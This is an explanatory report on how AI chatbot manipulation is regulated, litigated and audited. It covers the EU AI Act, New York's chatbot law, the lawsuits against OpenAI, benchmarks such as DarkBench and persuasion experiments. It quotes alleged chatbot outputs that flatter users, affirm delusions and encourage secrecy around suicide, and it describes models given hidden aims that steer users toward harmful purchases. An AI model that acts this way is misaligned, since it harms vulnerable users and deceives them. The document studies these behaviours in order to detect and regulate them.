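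The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Personalised recommendations can count as lawful persuasion if users understand how they work and can control them.

A chatbot is also not necessarily using a deceptive technique when it "hallucinates", meaning that it makes up a false answer without anyone having designed it to deceive. This is especially so if the provider has explained the system's limits and taken precautions. Ruth's assistant might have invented the deadline in this way, but a company would struggle to rely on this explanation if the assistant invented deadlines for the same fund in thousands of conversations.

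### Is the harm threshold too high?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's original proposal because it seemed to permit manipulation that was unlikely to harm an individual. They also argued that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. This is a particular problem with chatbots, because a lonely user may receive thousands of flattering replies that each have very little effect.

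Legislators answered part of this criticism. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm, but the final ban also covers other manipulative techniques and financial harm. According to the act's preamble, harm may accumulate over time. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether it adds to other harm.

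Even so, the threshold leaves out manipulation that changes people's decisions without doing them much damage. It also makes some serious cases hard to prove, since a regulator may have to separate the effect of a companion app from whatever had already made the user lonely. The SciencesPo clinic's view that the ban is of limited use for companion apps seems right for most of the conversations the clinic tested.

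The best argument for the harm threshold is that Article 5 is a complete ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission's unfairness test, Article 5 does not explicitly weigh harm against benefits. Without the threshold, the ban could outlaw the stop-smoking chatbot and many ordinary advertisements. Consumer law already covers less harmful commercial manipulation, including Ruth's false deadline.

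This makes the threshold defensible for deciding which systems to ban, but it would be a poor standard for passing an audit, because an assistant could mislead customers every day without doing any of them significant harm. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk systems but did not propose raising or lowering this threshold.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

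The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

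The code defines harmful manipulation as a risk of "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists deception, persuasion and personalised targeting as means of doing this, and emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. An auditor who only checked a model's statements for accuracy would therefore miss part of the risk.

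Signatories must evaluate their models, decide in advance how much risk they will accept and report the results. The code sets no limit on the number of manipulative messages or the size of their measured effect. It mostly covers what a model could do on a large scale, before anyone has complained. A model that could reliably persuade a million savers to buy an expensive fund might be a systemic risk, but a single saver buying it would not be.

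### New York's twelve features

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that requires no proof of harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S9051-B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. Companies may not offer users under 18 a chatbot with features that:

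- suggest that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present outputs as its personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or engage in *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement and praise
- bring up the user's emotions beyond what a direct reply requires
- use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
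- deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation
- endorse or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
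- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

A reviewer could find most of these features by reading a transcript. Replika's message about becoming a user's girlfriend was hard to fit into the European directive, but it would very probably break New York's law if the user were 15. The message implies both human feelings and a personal relationship, and the attorney general would not have to show that the teenager believed it or became dependent.

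Proving two of the features requires other evidence. To show that a chatbot used old personal information, an investigator would need records of earlier sessions. To show that it put engagement ahead of safety, they would probably need to know how the company designed or trained it.

The ban on deceiving minors relies partly on a predicted effect, since outputs count as deceptive if they have the "capacity or tendency" to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. Deception is much easier to prove under this standard than under the Federal Trade Commission's reasonable-consumer test.

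The law also affects adults, because a company may offer these features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It cannot rely on the user's word. If Ruth lived in New York and the company had not checked her age, the assistant's remark that it would be sad if she did not trust it could be an illegal emotional appeal, and its remark about worrying her daughter might count as encouraging secrecy. The law's list does not include the false Friday deadline.

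*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A homework assistant that tells a pupil her second draft is better might count as giving a personal opinion. If the pupil mentioned her dyslexia on Monday, the assistant could not use that information on Tuesday to make an explanation easier to read. The law exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state's Business Council called the definition of a chatbot overly broad and thought the bill would cut minors off from essential tools.

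These burdens are real, and the law imposes them without evidence that every feature on the list harms children. But waiting for such evidence has drawbacks too, because emotional dependence may take months to develop, and researchers can't ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot that encourages them to isolate themselves. Banning chatbots from encouraging secrecy or self-harm seems easy to justify without an experiment. The ban on remembering personal information is harder to defend, because memory can make a chatbot a better tutor as well as more manipulative.

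The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and destruction of illegally obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. If every offending message is a separate violation, the size of the penalty could depend heavily on how often a tactic is used, even though its effect does not matter to liability.

### What California's auditor has to check

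A law California enacted in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to carry out and publish a child safety risk assessment every year and to submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy adds that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks, and that the auditor must determine whether they comply with the law.

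The auditor therefore checks whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether its chatbot manipulates children. For example, a company's assessment might identify emotional dependence as a risk and describe break reminders as its solution. The auditor could find that the company had complied without establishing that the reminders made any child less dependent. This is a process test of the company's safety work, whereas New York's law tests the chatbot's behaviour.

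An assessment can still reveal evidence that transcripts don't contain, such as a company's own research on how long children use the product and what happens when the design changes. Publishing the assessment also lets outsiders compare the company's predictions with later complaints. But the company assesses its own product first, so the assessment's value depends largely on how far the auditor can question the evidence the company chose.

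### What Florida alleges against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, was the first lawsuit by an American state against OpenAI. It also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. All ten claims rely on the same 171 paragraphs of introduction and alleged facts, so none rests on only one kind of evidence. But some depend mainly on what ChatGPT wrote, others on what happened to users, and others on how OpenAI advertised the chatbot.

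The chat logs matter most to the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to manipulate people into longer conversations. Allan Brooks, for example, began by musing about mathematics and, according to the complaint, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a discovery that broke modern cryptography. When he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it allegedly replied, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." It also allegedly told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately.

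Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined these logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Those figures are good evidence of a pattern in one extreme case, but little evidence of how ChatGPT treats ordinary users. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

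Other quoted conversations concern people who died. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that when he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT told him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Florida takes these quotations from a lawsuit against OpenAI over his death. New York's law would now treat a message like this as encouraging secrecy, without requiring proof of what it caused.

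Florida's claims for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn depend much more on injuries, because the state must show that OpenAI's conduct caused them. The state points to suicides, shootings, addiction and cognitive decline. Some of its evidence for causation is weak. For example, the complaint cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time using ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but lonely people may also choose to use it for longer.

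Florida's claims for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation center on OpenAI's marketing. The state cites OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and advertisements that show ChatGPT handling health, farming and business tasks without mentioning errors. As in federal deception cases, a court could judge these statements without measuring how any conversation affected users. For fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida also alleges that consumers relied on the statements and that minors came to harm as a result.

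The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns and emotional language is a misrepresentation, because it falsely presents the chatbot as having human characteristics. If a court agreed, a transcript could be evidence of deceptive advertising as well as of what the product did.

Florida's unfairness claim could also allow more of a process test than federal law does. The complaint quotes a state definition under which a practice that offends public policy is unfair if it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The word "or" seems to make immorality a ground separate from injury, and the Federal Trade Commission has dropped that ground. The state also alleges substantial injuries that users could not reasonably have avoided, so it does not rely on immorality alone.

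In one of the two remaining consumer claims, Florida alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which does not require manipulation. In the other, it alleges that OpenAI's practices are unconscionable, and it accepts that it must show both a process element (the lack of a meaningful choice) and an outcome element (unreasonably one-sided terms). The tenth claim, public nuisance, depends on wider harm to public health and safety.

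OpenAI disputes the state's account. In a statement quoted in WZID's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, it said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals in the case to seek real-world support. If the full logs confirm this, the few selected quotations will have been misleading, though a chatbot could recommend a helpline and still make matters worse in its next message. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* covers the company's defence in three separate suits over a shooting at Florida State University. In those suits, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a "product". If courts accept the second argument, Florida's design defect claim could fail whatever the transcripts contain.

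The state's case is still at an early stage. Dickerson reported in September 2026 that a federal judge had returned it to the Florida courts (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Eight more states sue

On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises their allegations, which draw on the same three kinds of evidence as Florida's:

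- **What ChatGPT wrote:** OpenAI designed it to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and it reinforced users' delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.
- **Injuries:** it endangered children and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others.
- **Marketing:** OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks.

The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, a demand that goes well beyond manipulation.

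OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company acknowledged that no system is perfect and said it would work with experts on further safeguards. Its current protections are relevant to whether it took reasonable care, but their existence does not show how well they work.

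According to Newsroom America, the states' theory is that OpenAI built users' trust and then abused it. That sounds much like undue influence, but the states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they cannot simply prove that users trusted ChatGPT and then require OpenAI to show that it didn't abuse that trust.

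## How are manipulative tactics flagged in AI transcripts, and how reliable are the flags?

The states suing OpenAI quote some alarming messages from ChatGPT, but a few quotations cannot show how often a chatbot writes such things. To find out, an auditor can carry out a *transcript audit*, a review of an AI system's conversations that records which tactics appear and how often. An auditor checking Ruth's assistant might do the following:

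1. Write a list of tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, with a definition and examples of each.
2. Collect conversations, by sending the assistant fixed prompts, having another language model play the customer, or obtaining logs from real customers.
3. Label each reply for each tactic. People can do this, or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model instructed to label or score the output of an AI system.
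4. Have at least two people label the same sample separately, then check how often they agree with each other and with the LLM judge.
5. Report a rate, such as 30 false deadlines in 1,000 replies, and explain where the conversations came from.

### Choosing the tactics

Much later work draws on a list of persuasive mechanisms in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, compiled the list from research in psychology, computing and other fields. They linked each mechanism to features of a model's output and ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to harm a person's ability to decide for themselves.

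| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fear, threats, making people doubt their sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating emotions | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
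| Alteration of choice environment | Framing, decoy options, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or mood | Lower |

El-Sayed and colleagues focused on process partly because outcomes vary widely between people. For example, a chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. Google's later study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on this work but also measures outcomes.

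The list describes what can make a system persuasive, which is much broader than what makes it manipulative. It includes politeness, so an auditor who flagged every feature on it would flag almost every reply from a polite assistant. Auditors therefore need narrower definitions, and the ones they have chosen differ considerably from each other.

### Fixed prompts: DarkBench and DarkBench+

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, fostering a sense of friendship to retain users, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it). In one prompt, a user who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend.

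The behaviours appeared at an average rate of 48 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61 percent. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79 percent, and sycophancy the least common, at 13 percent.

These rates are weak evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour. The rates also include behaviour that may be dangerous but doesn't manipulate the user, such as writing an essay in favour of starvation diets on request. Kran and colleagues left out false urgency and making people feel guilty for declining, because they thought chatbots rarely did these things. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score on DarkBench and still send Ruth the false deadline and the remark about trust.

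In 2026, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) expanded the test to 10 categories, 24 subcategories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and tested nearly 40 models. One new category covers exploiting a user's admitted lack of knowledge, and another covers evading difficult questions. Two more apply only to models that show their reasoning. Three LLM judges voted on each label, and human experts checked a sample. The average rate was 28.2 percent in Chinese and 28.9 percent in English.

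Much of the fall from 48 to about 29 percent probably comes from changes to the test's prompts, categories and judges. Llama 3 70B, an older model that anyone can download, scored 61 percent on DarkBench and 30 percent on the English version of DarkBench+, even though the model had not changed. Its rate for posing as a person fell from 60 percent to zero.

The measured rate of manipulation also depends on how refusals are counted. Liu and colleagues excluded replies in which a model refused to answer on safety grounds. If a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and manipulates the user in 10 of the other 40, its rate is 25 percent under this rule, but 10 percent if refusals count as acceptable replies.

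### Simulated users: willingness to persuade

A fixed prompt usually gets only one reply. To study longer exchanges, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) used three language models in their Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They instructed the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who initially disagreed, and a third labelled whether each of the persuader's messages attempted to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts and opinions to calls for murder and human trafficking.

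This evaluation measures whether a model tries to persuade, not how well it persuades. Auditors call these *propensity* and *efficacy*. For manipulation, propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under stated conditions, and efficacy is how far it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. Kowal and colleagues had good reasons to measure attempts, since an argument that fails on one person may work on another, and researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can talk real people into terrorism.

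GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on such topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini's rate fell to 75 percent when the researchers removed two sentences from its instructions, one describing the task as research and the other telling it to persuade as if its life depended on it. In another comparison, its rate was about 90 percent on a low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on a high one. Audits that report a model's propensity to persuade without the instructions and settings used therefore omit much of the result.

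Persuasion need not be manipulative, and every model in the 2025 study also argued for the harmless statements. On the harmful topics, the main problem is what the model argues for, whatever tactics it uses. The evaluation is therefore a good test of whether a model will refuse to help someone spread dangerous ideas, but weaker evidence about whether an assistant would manipulate a customer like Ruth without being told to persuade her.

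### How often do reviewers agree?

Simple agreement rates can mislead when a tactic is rare. If two reviewers each flag 5 percent of replies at random, they will agree on about 90 percent of them, because both leave most replies unflagged. Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, a score that corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

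In DarkBench, one of the three LLM judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human reviewers about sycophancy 89 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. All three judges agreed closely with the reviewers on harmful content, with kappas of at least 0.90. For sneaking, the behaviour with the highest reported rate, the kappas were between 0.42 and 0.56.

The choice of judge also changed the overall result. On the same replies, the average rate was 32 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 43 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48 percent with GPT-4o, which matches the headline figure. The judges agreed more about which models were worse, and all three gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest or joint highest. DarkBench is therefore better evidence for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them misbehaves.

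People also disagree with each other. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students labelled 4,000 film dialogues, three to each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative had a kappa of 0.596, which the researchers call moderate. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 dialogues, or 73 percent. In the persuasion study, three researchers discussed borderline cases and then labelled a sample of messages, with a kappa of 0.57. For harmless facts it was only 0.15, perhaps because stating a fact and arguing for it can look similar.

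An LLM judge that matches the majority of human reviewers may therefore be matching a two-to-one vote. Wang and colleagues released one version of their dataset with majority labels and another with only the unanimous cases. An auditor could similarly report one rate using majority labels and another using only unanimous cases, to show how much the result depends on borderline cases.

Another way to check labels is to control the chatbot's instructions. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of simulated conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate the user, persuade them or simply help. Human reviewers then labelled the conversations. Researchers can compare these labels with the instructions, but a mismatch doesn't prove a label wrong, because a chatbot told to manipulate may fail to do so and one told only to persuade may manipulate anyway.

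Identifying the specific tactic is harder than detecting manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports that when a language model was given no examples, only 19 percent of its flags for the tactic of denial in the MentalManip dialogues were correct, and it found only 6 percent of the real cases.

Narrow definitions can help raters agree. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters looked for a few specific tactics in companion apps' replies to users who were saying goodbye, such as ignoring the goodbye or trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Their agreement scores were between 0.91 and 1.00 for every app. The blacklist in European consumer law has a similar advantage because it describes particular practices. However, a study of goodbyes can't show what an app does in the rest of the conversation.

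Yes-or-no labels for manipulation are more reliable than scores for how manipulative a message is. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at different strengths, GPT-4o identified the intended level 86 percent of the time on the simplest scale but only 2 percent on a 100-level scale, where it kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score 15 tactics from 0 to 10 in conversations between 13 models and simulated users. The judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of human reviewers, after an adjustment for differences in how harshly the reviewers scored. This means that the human scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores. The paper cites a tiny p-value as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but the p-value is only evidence that the correlation isn't zero. The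 judge was told not to "give 0 lightly" and to find as many tactics as possible, which probably raised its scores.

Even perfect agreement would show only that reviewers recognise the same tactics, and not that those tactics change anyone's beliefs.

### What a single message hides

Some tactics may appear only after several messages. In CogManip's four-turn conversations, models tended to blur definitions early on, invent facts in the middle, and use emotional blackmail or try to make the user dependent towards the end. A one-reply test would have missed many of these cases.

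When Kowal and colleagues extended their conversations to ten turns, however, attempts to persuade became less common as the models drifted off the subject. Both studies used simulated users and much shorter exchanges than Ruth's three weeks, so neither shows what happens in a long relationship with a real customer.

An LLM judge also needs the earlier messages to interpret the later ones. The remark about trust on its own does not show that the assistant has already discouraged Ruth from asking her daughter.

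### When most of the flags are wrong

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose an auditor runs a judge on 100,000 replies to real customers, of which 1 in 1,000 is manipulative. The judge flags 95 percent of the manipulative replies (its *sensitivity*) and passes 98 percent of the rest (its *specificity*).

The judge flags 95 of the 100 manipulative replies. It also flags 2 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,998. So only 95 of its 2,093 flags, about 4.5 percent, are correct.

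The same judge would look excellent on a benchmark where manipulation is common. If 300 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, it would flag 285 of them and only 14 of the harmless ones, so about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. Benchmarks often contain a lot of manipulation because researchers look for it. About 70 percent of the dialogues in MentalManip are manipulative. When Wang and colleagues searched film scripts for suitable dialogues, they checked 1,378 that GPT-4 had flagged and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative.

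False alarms also inflate the reported rate. In the example, the judge flags 2.1 percent of replies, about 21 times the true rate. The auditor could subtract the expected false alarms, but this requires knowing the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were actually 98.1 percent, the judge would flag about 1,993 replies. An auditor who assumed 98 percent would expect about 2,000 false alarms from harmless replies alone, and would conclude that there was no manipulation.

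A better solution is for people to read the flagged replies, since 2,093 is a manageable number and 100,000 usually is not. They should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, to look for tactics it missed. Human review matters most when each flag has legal consequences. If New York's attorney general could treat every offending message as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $52 million for the 2,093 flags but about $2.4 million for the 95 real cases.

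### Selective truth and omission

People checking flags can remove false alarms, but some manipulation leaves nothing in the transcript to flag. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Ruth that the fund grew by 9 percent last year but doesn't mention that a cheaper fund with similar investments grew by 11 percent. El-Sayed and colleagues list this tactic as cherry-picking, but a judge that reads only the conversation can't detect the omission or verify whether the Friday deadline is real.

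The auditor can give the judge more information, such as the terms of the offer, the fund's fees and the returns of similar funds. The auditor can also list the facts that any fair description of the fund should include, and flag conversations that leave them out. British consumer law similarly requires traders to include compulsory fees in the total price. Such a list works well for a standard product, but it is much harder to write one for advice about politics or a marriage, where people disagree about what a fair answer should include.

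Some omissions show up only when an auditor compares conversations. The assistant might mention the fund's fees to experienced investors but not to lonely customers, and each conversation would look acceptable by itself. To test for this, the auditor could simulate pairs of customers who ask the same questions about the fund and differ only in whether they mention living alone, then count how often the assistant brings up the fees with each.

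## How are the effects of AI influence on people measured?

To estimate how much difference an assistant like Ruth's makes to what people believe and do, researchers run randomised experiments with other people.

Suppose an auditor recruits 600 adults with savings. Each first rates the statement "This fund would be a good place for my money" from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to the assistant about the fund, while the other half talk to it about holiday plans. Everyone then rates the statement again. Finally, each person receives a $10 bonus and chooses whether to keep it or put it into the fund.

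The change in a person's rating is their *belief shift*. It is weak evidence of influence by itself, because people often give a slightly different answer the second time. If ratings rise by an average of 9 points after talking about the fund and 2 points after talking about holidays, the estimated effect is the difference, 7 points. The bonus is a check on the ratings, because people can move a slider to please a researcher without losing money, though $10 is far less than $40,000.

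A control group that chats to an AI system about holidays rules out the possibility that simply chatting to an AI system caused the difference between groups. A control group that read a leaflet about the fund would instead test whether a conversation adds anything to the leaflet's information. One that talked to an honest version of the assistant would isolate the effect of the manipulation.

### Odds ratios and sample sizes

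Suppose 20 percent of the control group put their bonus into the fund, compared with 30 percent of those who discussed it with the assistant. Researchers often report such results as an *odds ratio*, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are 30 to 70 after the conversation and 20 to 80 in the control group:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of 1.71 reflects a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of people who invested, which is a 50 percent increase, not a 71 percent one. A rise from 2 percent to about 3.4 percent would give the same odds ratio, so an audit should report the percentages as well.

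The auditor also has to decide how many people to recruit. By convention, researchers often aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's *power*) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none (the *significance level*). With those settings, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. To detect 20 percent against 30 percent, the auditor needs about 290 people per group. To detect 20 percent against 22 percent takes about 6,500, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

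Small effects can still matter. If an assistant talks to a million savers, an effect of 2 percentage points means 20,000 more people buy the fund. The auditor's study of 600 people would usually miss an effect of that size, and a company could then truthfully report that the study found no significant difference.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

These experiments often measure political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

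The conversations lasted about nine minutes and shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

They also measured how much various changes to the models added:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
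|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

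The small effect of personal information is reassuring about targeted political messages, but less so about Ruth's case. The models had details such as a participant's age, party and initial opinion, whereas Ruth's assistant had weeks of private conversations with her.

Models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The estimated correlation was strong (0.76) but very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce facts so quickly. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that result in its title.

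When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average was under six claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore receive six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

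However, people may not have been persuaded because of the false claims. When the researchers told a model to make up information in one condition, its accuracy fell further but it did not become more persuasive. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. An auditor who measured only how much a model persuaded people would have no reason to object to them.

### Assistants with hidden aims

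It is hard to say whether someone who changes their mind about taxes is better or worse off. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided this problem by designing scenarios in which one option suited the imaginary user best and the other three were harmful. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For the purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, an overpriced product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the user's budget.

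Participants rated the four options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The first version had instructions to help the user impartially. The second had a hidden aim, with points for steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Scenarios | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
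|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant in the financial scenarios and 62.3 percent for the one with a hidden aim. The odds ratio is about 4 using the figures in the results section and about 3 using those in the abstract, so the effect is large either way. Even users of the neutral assistant often switched to a harmful option, so an auditor can't attribute every bad decision to manipulation.

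The list of tactics made almost no difference. The second assistant could use any tactic it already knew and was also told to consider each person's vulnerabilities before replying, so this result does not show that tactics are harmless.

Most participants did not notice the assistant's hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, 87 percent of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim found it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Customer satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation. Among those whose assistant also had a list of tactics, 29 percent mentioned such signs, so the extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

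The main weakness is that nobody was spending their own money. People might be more careful with real savings, or less careful with an assistant they had trusted for months.

### Telling manipulation from a good argument

Sabour and colleagues could call a decision harmful because they wrote the options. Auditors of real products often have only the size of the effect, and a good argument can produce the same odds ratio as an invented deadline. Hackenburg and colleagues had the most success with an instruction to provide facts and evidence, which an honest adviser should also do.

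One response is to compare the chatbot's influence with a kind of influence that people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses *deliberative polls* as the comparison. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again to see how their opinions have changed.

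Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six chatbots, three-quarters of them about a set of these proposals and the rest about travel. The chatbots had instructions to discuss the proposals, not to argue for a particular side. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, so it probably came from discussing the proposals.

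This is mildly reassuring about how ordinary chatbots discuss politics, but much less useful as a test for manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a fair process, but it compares the outcomes of two processes. A chatbot would score well if it used invented statistics to move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. It would also score well if it moved them three times as far as the poll on every question, because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the shifts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change minds in very different ways from deliberation, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

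Their own results include such a difference. Deliberation had brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans closer together, while talking to a chatbot left the gap about the same. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this explanation.

The polls also have limits as a standard of good influence. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and the results go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot with newer or better information might be right to move people in the opposite direction. Nobody has held a deliberative poll about Ruth's fund. An auditor could ask a panel of savers to question independent financial advisers about it, but would need a new panel for almost every product.

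### The people researchers cannot test

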